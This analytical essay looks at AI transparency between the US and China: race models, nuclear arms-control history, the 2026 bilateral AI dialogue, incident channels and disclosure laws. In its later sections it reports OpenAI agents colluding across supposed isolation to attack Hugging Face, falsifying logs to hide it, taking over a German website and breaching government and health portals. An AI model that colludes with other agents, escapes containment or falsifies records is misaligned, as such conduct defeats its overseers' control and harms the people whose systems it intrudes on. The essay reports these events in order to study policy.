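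Disclosing capabilities is dangerous in these models partly because the teams consider a disaster no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption in their model of a moratorium, and dropping it makes a large difference here too. Suppose success is still worth 1 and defeat 0, but a disaster is worth −1. In the close race with public capabilities, the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If a disaster is worth −4, the leader can take full precautions even though both teams know how close they are, because the laggard would rather lose than accept the more than 20 per cent chance of disaster needed to win.

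As in the earlier games, this helps only if both sides take the danger seriously. In the models, they do, because every team knows exactly how its safety affects the chance of disaster, but real governments don't know this.

Information about safety therefore affects governments differently from information about rank. If a government hears that a rival is six weeks behind, it learns how much it could gain from a shortcut, which can start the race to cut safety that Armstrong and colleagues describe. News that a system evaded its developers' controls shows the harm a shortcut could do, and may make governments less willing to join that race.

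In practice the two kinds of information overlap. When a developer publishes a detailed report on how its AI system broke out of a test environment, rivals also learn that it has a system able to do so. The developer could reduce this problem by describing the failure and the remedy without publishing the system's scores, or by delaying some details until other developers have similar systems. It probably couldn't eliminate the problem, especially when the failure requires impressive abilities.

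The models also understate the confusion that secrecy causes. They assume that states unable to see each other's capabilities still know the full range of possibilities and judge the odds correctly, which the Americans of 1957 did not do. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged Franklin Roosevelt to pursue the atomic bomb, later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Where governments would otherwise rely on rumours and boasts, accurate disclosure can help more than the models suggest.

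The models also leave out agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could let each state make its restraint conditional on the others'. Roussel and colleagues suspect the reverse, that states less sure of who is ahead would be more willing to accept a joint pause, but they have not yet added this uncertainty to their model.

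These omissions weaken the case against disclosing capabilities but don't remove it. Two rivals that are close in the race, hostile and sceptical of the danger could still react to better information as the models predict.

### Which safety work rivals could share

Bostrom's approval of openness about safety methods depends on being able to separate safety from capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and their colleagues, looks at where rivals could separate the two. It begins with a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

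Cooperation on AI safety could go wrong in four ways. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall and his colleagues consider these dangers for four areas of work:

| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking a claim about a system rarely makes the system more capable | Joint design may expose details of chips, or let a partner hide a way to fake compliance |
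| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all parties already know | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Pooled chips and software make large safety experiments affordable | The same equipment can train other models, and a partner could tamper with it |
| Evaluation methods | Countries can understand and build on each other's test results | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it |

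They consider verification methods and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They suggest that rivals develop verification methods in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Protocols include a common definition of an AI incident, which would let countries compare their reports. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that never become public.

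The evaluation row shows how easily safety work can improve capabilities. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need such techniques to find out how dangerous a model could be, but rivals can use them to improve their own models' performance. Tests for sensitive abilities, such as attacking computer networks, may also require secrets about a country's defences. Rivals could more safely share tests for whether a model produces false or biased content.

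Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same double effect. Bostrom's claim that openness about safety methods is clearly good is therefore too strong for methods like this one.

The assessment by Bucknall and his colleagues is careful, but it relies on expert judgement about each area and does not measure how much any past exchange helped a rival. They also did not compare the benefits of cooperation across the four areas, and a protocol may be safe to share because it contains little useful new information.

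### Comparing the six kinds of transparency

The harm from arming or alarming a rival counts towards h in the earlier break-even calculation. The evidence about this harm is much better for some of the six practices than for others.

| Practice | Likely effect | Main danger | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Speeds up AI and lets outsiders check claims, but helps followers catch up | The leader loses time it could use for safety work | Moderate that followers catch up within months, weak on how much publication contributes |
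| Releasing model weights | Lets outsiders study and use the model | Any lead from that model disappears, and nobody can recall the weights | Strong that rivals gain, weak on whether catastrophe becomes likelier |
| Disclosing capabilities | Calms rivals that overestimate each other or are far apart | Close and hostile rivals cut safety | Weak and mixed, from models that depend on their assumptions and a few historical cases |
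| Disclosing safety methods and test results | Prevents accidents and may convince leaders that the danger is real | Some methods improve capabilities, and test results can reveal who is ahead | Moderate for methods that only prevent accidents, weak for the rest, and based mainly on expert judgement |
| Reporting incidents | Helps others avoid the same mistake and shows what cutting corners can cost | Reports may reveal a weakness or an unexpected ability | Weak, because the argument is plausible but nobody has tested it on AI rivals |
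| Opening facilities to inspection | Makes verified limits possible | Inspectors see secrets that a rival can exploit | Fairly strong from past arms control, but untested for limits on AI training |

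## What states and AI developers have disclosed so far

Realists expect the United States and China to make agreements that require little of them and leave out inspection, and they expect both governments and companies to disclose less as AI becomes more valuable. Their critics expect the obligations in these agreements to grow as the danger becomes easier to see. A hotline fits both predictions, because even bitter rivals want to avoid an accidental war. A better test would be whether later agreements add obligations that either side finds burdensome.

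### Four nuclear cases

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

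Whichever side moved first would have been exposed while it waited for the other. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. This commitment problem helped to defeat the plan, even though the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger about as visible as it could be.

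Nathan Sears saw such failures as a problem for realism. His doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), traced them to rivalry between great powers, whose leaders came to treat the danger as a matter of national security instead of a threat to everyone. This describes 1946 well, but it doesn't fully explain why the national view prevailed. Even leaders who understood the common danger perfectly could have feared disarming first.

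President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 is the closest precedent for transparency without arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union would have exchanged plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. The Soviet Union had more to lose from it, because Americans already published a good deal about their own forces. A year later, American U-2 planes began photographing Soviet territory without permission, and their pictures helped to show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared. Accurate information did calm an exaggerated fear, as advocates of transparency would expect, but the United States had to get it by spying.

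The two countries accepted much more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and each side could station staff outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The treaty is evidence against realists who think great powers never accept intrusive checks. They can point out that both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so cheating could not have given either a decisive advantage. It also took 41 years to get from Baruch's plan to these inspections, and governments may not have that long with AI.

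New START, in force from 2011, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the design. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, so the agreed limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met that November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

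These cases support the realists about when states will agree and on what terms. Danger alone did not bring agreement in 1946, and openness depended heavily on political relations. But the INF Treaty shows that great powers sometimes open military sites to a rival when doing so threatens neither side's survival.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the US and Chinese governments recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI. Their first official dialogue, held in Geneva six months later, had modest results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the delegations were poorly matched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign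 policy officials.

Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

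Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue, although AI was advancing fast and incidents were becoming more common. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face two months later, so the attack cannot have prompted the decision to talk, though it may have influenced what the governments discussed.

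The main results came in September, during Xi's visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

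The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are discussing AI far more capable than humans. Beijing still calls the forum the AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

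The AI dialogue is part of the US-China trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both, and they held the first AI session in September, according to a Chinese government statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue more senior backing than the Geneva talks had. The link to trade could also give each side a reason to keep its word on AI, if breaking it would endanger the trade deal. But a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the exchange of warnings about AI.

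### What the governments agreed in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, which is more than either government had promised in September. But he was only stating an expectation, and sharing methods does not oblige anyone to keep a dangerous model off the market.

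Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced separately that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone from his earlier argument that regulation would help China, but KJZZ did not report what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

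The understanding on military AI covers more decisions than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, but it is less formal. The White House included the Lima understanding in its written account of that meeting, while no written statement after the Shenzhen talks contained the new one, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi was more general in his published remarks, calling on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

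| Subject | What the governments announced | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Regular exchanges on risks and benefits | Which risks, and whether the talks should lead to rules |
| Incident channel (September) | A direct line between the two governments | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Testing (10 November) | Bessent expected an exchange of good practice | Which tests, and what follows if a model fails |
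| Military AI (20 November) | Bessent said humans would stay involved in major decisions | Which decisions are major, how much involvement is enough, and how anyone would check |
| "Joint guardrails" (20 November) | Trump said he and Xi would create some | Nearly everything |

The promise on military AI would be hard to check even if both governments wrote it down. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. There are also reasons to break the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge of launch decisions,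 because automation could appeal to weaker states that were losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Teams from both countries had been meeting online and in person to settle the agenda and the participants. The report was written before the event, so it does not establish whether the round took place or what came of it. The announcements by Bessent and Trump remain the strongest evidence of what was achieved in November.

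This is close to what realists would predict. Every item is among the least demanding forms of cooperation, and none limits what either country may build. Competition also continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. According to VOA, he said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

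Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve AI safety talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This explanation also fits realism because, in Grieco's terms, a state worries more about relative gains when it is losing ground, so a president who feels safely ahead can accept some cooperation. If Chan is right, the talks could become harder as China catches up. He considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

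The critics can still point out that within six months, the two governments went from having no official dialogue to announcing a channel, an exchange on testing and a shared position on military AI. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. The record is too short to tell whether the talks will lead to more demanding promises.

### What an incident channel would need

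A direct line between governments helps only if they learn of incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. Suppose that companies notice 80 per cent of serious incidents and report 70 per cent of those to their government, which passes on half of those reports. The rival government would hear about only 28 per cent of serious incidents.

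The threshold for issuing a warning also matters. Triolo would expect a warning when an AI agent breaks into websites in the other country. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command systems. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one might exclude the early signs most useful for preventing a disaster.

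The other side may not believe even a prompt call. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Suppose American officials find a Chinese agent inside a power grid and think an accident and an attack equally likely. If China would call to claim an accident after every real accident and after 80 per cent of attacks, its call should raise their estimate of an accident only to about 56 per cent. A warning that arrives before the Americans have noticed anything is more convincing. If China would send one after half of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, their estimate should rise to about 91 per cent.

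The channel would therefore be most valuable when a government can warn its rival early, which requires a company to know quickly what its own systems are doing. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the American government might have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week.

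### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a wider institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. As China presented it, the organisation would help countries coordinate AI policies and technical standards, and give developing countries better access to the technology. It would not require China or anyone else to stop building a particular kind of system.

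Realists would see this proposal as an attempt to gain influence. A country that hosts an institution and helps write its rules can favour its own companies, and governments that receive Chinese technology may support Chinese standards. Chatham House observes that China is strengthening its parallel institutions while the United States withdraws from existing ones. Whatever China's motives, poor countries may still benefit from cheaper AI, and common standards could make later agreements easier to write. But the proposal is weak evidence that great powers will accept limits on themselves.

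The two governments also disagree about what their dialogue is for. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it an important route to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports talks but has said they must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Washington has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

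They agree more about dangers from third parties. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. If Snidal's reasoning about relative gains is right, these should be among the easiest subjects to agree on.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

People outside the AI companies revealed some of the most important incidents of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. According to ThePrint, Reuters revealed in September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board for other agents. Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents got into an Australian government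 site.

On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published unusually detailed investigations of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done.

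This was useful disclosure of the kind that might change leaders' minds about the danger. It showed that agents could coordinate without permission and that isolating them had failed, so other developers could check their own systems for the same problems. It also revealed to China and every competitor that OpenAI had agents capable of working together on a large intrusion. There is no good evidence yet on whether the reports made rivals more careful or more eager to catch up.

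The victim of the attack also had its own reasons to speak publicly about it. A company that loses control of a system internally may face no such pressure, so the public record probably leaves out many failures that did no visible harm outside the company. Chatham House notes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do, and security reasons to hide their weaknesses.

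### Disclosure by law and by choice

Governments have begun to require AI developers to disclose some information before anyone outside the company is hurt. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its regulators.

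These laws differ in who receives the information. Anyone, including rivals, can read the published frameworks. California's incident reports go to an emergency agency, which can keep the details confidential and publish anonymised summaries. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report and protects some secrets, but outsiders learn much less than they did from the METR investigation. China likewise requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Such rules could create a channel between the two governments if each were willing to pass on what it learned.

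California law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that causes no physical harm would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model having deceived its developer to get around its controls. A developer could therefore comply with the law without disclosing an event that would greatly interest Beijing.

The European Commission also has a code of practice on transparency, safety and security. Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow it, but considers it vulnerable to political pressure because it is voluntary. Regulators have few means of checking what companies tell them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

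AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to 41 in December 2025. The index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models, risks and users.

| Company | Score in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
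| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |

The fall in scores fits the realist prediction of growing secrecy, but it overstates the change because the researchers raised their standards in 2025 and added companies not rated before, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Competition for customers alone could also explain the secrecy. Companies that are open in one way are not necessarily open in others. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release the weights of powerful models, yet they score below several American companies that keep theirs secret.

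Competition can occasionally push companies towards openness. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see problems as they arise and would not depend on a company to report them. They could also examine sensitive work without publishing it, which would avoid part of the conflict between openness and secrecy.

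However, a pledge means little until evaluators have access and are free to report what they find. A company that can end the arrangement whenever it likes still controls much of what outsiders learn. Rivals abroad would also have to trust the evaluators. American evaluators in an American laboratory may reassure Congress, but Chinese officials would have reason to suspect them of hiding military work.

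The most revealing disclosures followed incidents, usually after a victim or a journalist had made secrecy impossible. Laws produce information more regularly, but much of it stays with governments. Rivalry has mostly encouraged companies to withhold details, though the matching pledges on evaluators are a partial exception. Almost none of this disclosure came from a government trying to reassure a foreign rival, the use of transparency that matters most for preventing a race between states.

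### Whether a crisis would bring deeper agreements

Chatham House thinks a serious system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis. In its view, the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes. China's objection applies mainly to the most intrusive inspections, and much less to counting chips or measuring power use.

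The Cold War partly supports this view. In the ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted at least seven a year, and Moscow offered no more than three. The crisis led to agreements that each side could check from a distance, but the number of nuclear weapons kept rising.

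The incidents of 2026 had a similar but smaller effect. The incident channel came two months after the Hugging Face attack, and Trump announced the joint guardrails after a series of US technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director. A worse incident might bring firmer promises. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or prolong a war.

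Waiting for a crisis to prompt cooperation is a poor plan because its effect would depend on who suffered and whom they blamed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both superpowers came close to the same disaster, but an AI accident that crippled only one country could look like an attack by the other and might speed up the race. A severe enough loss of control could also leave governments unable to respond.
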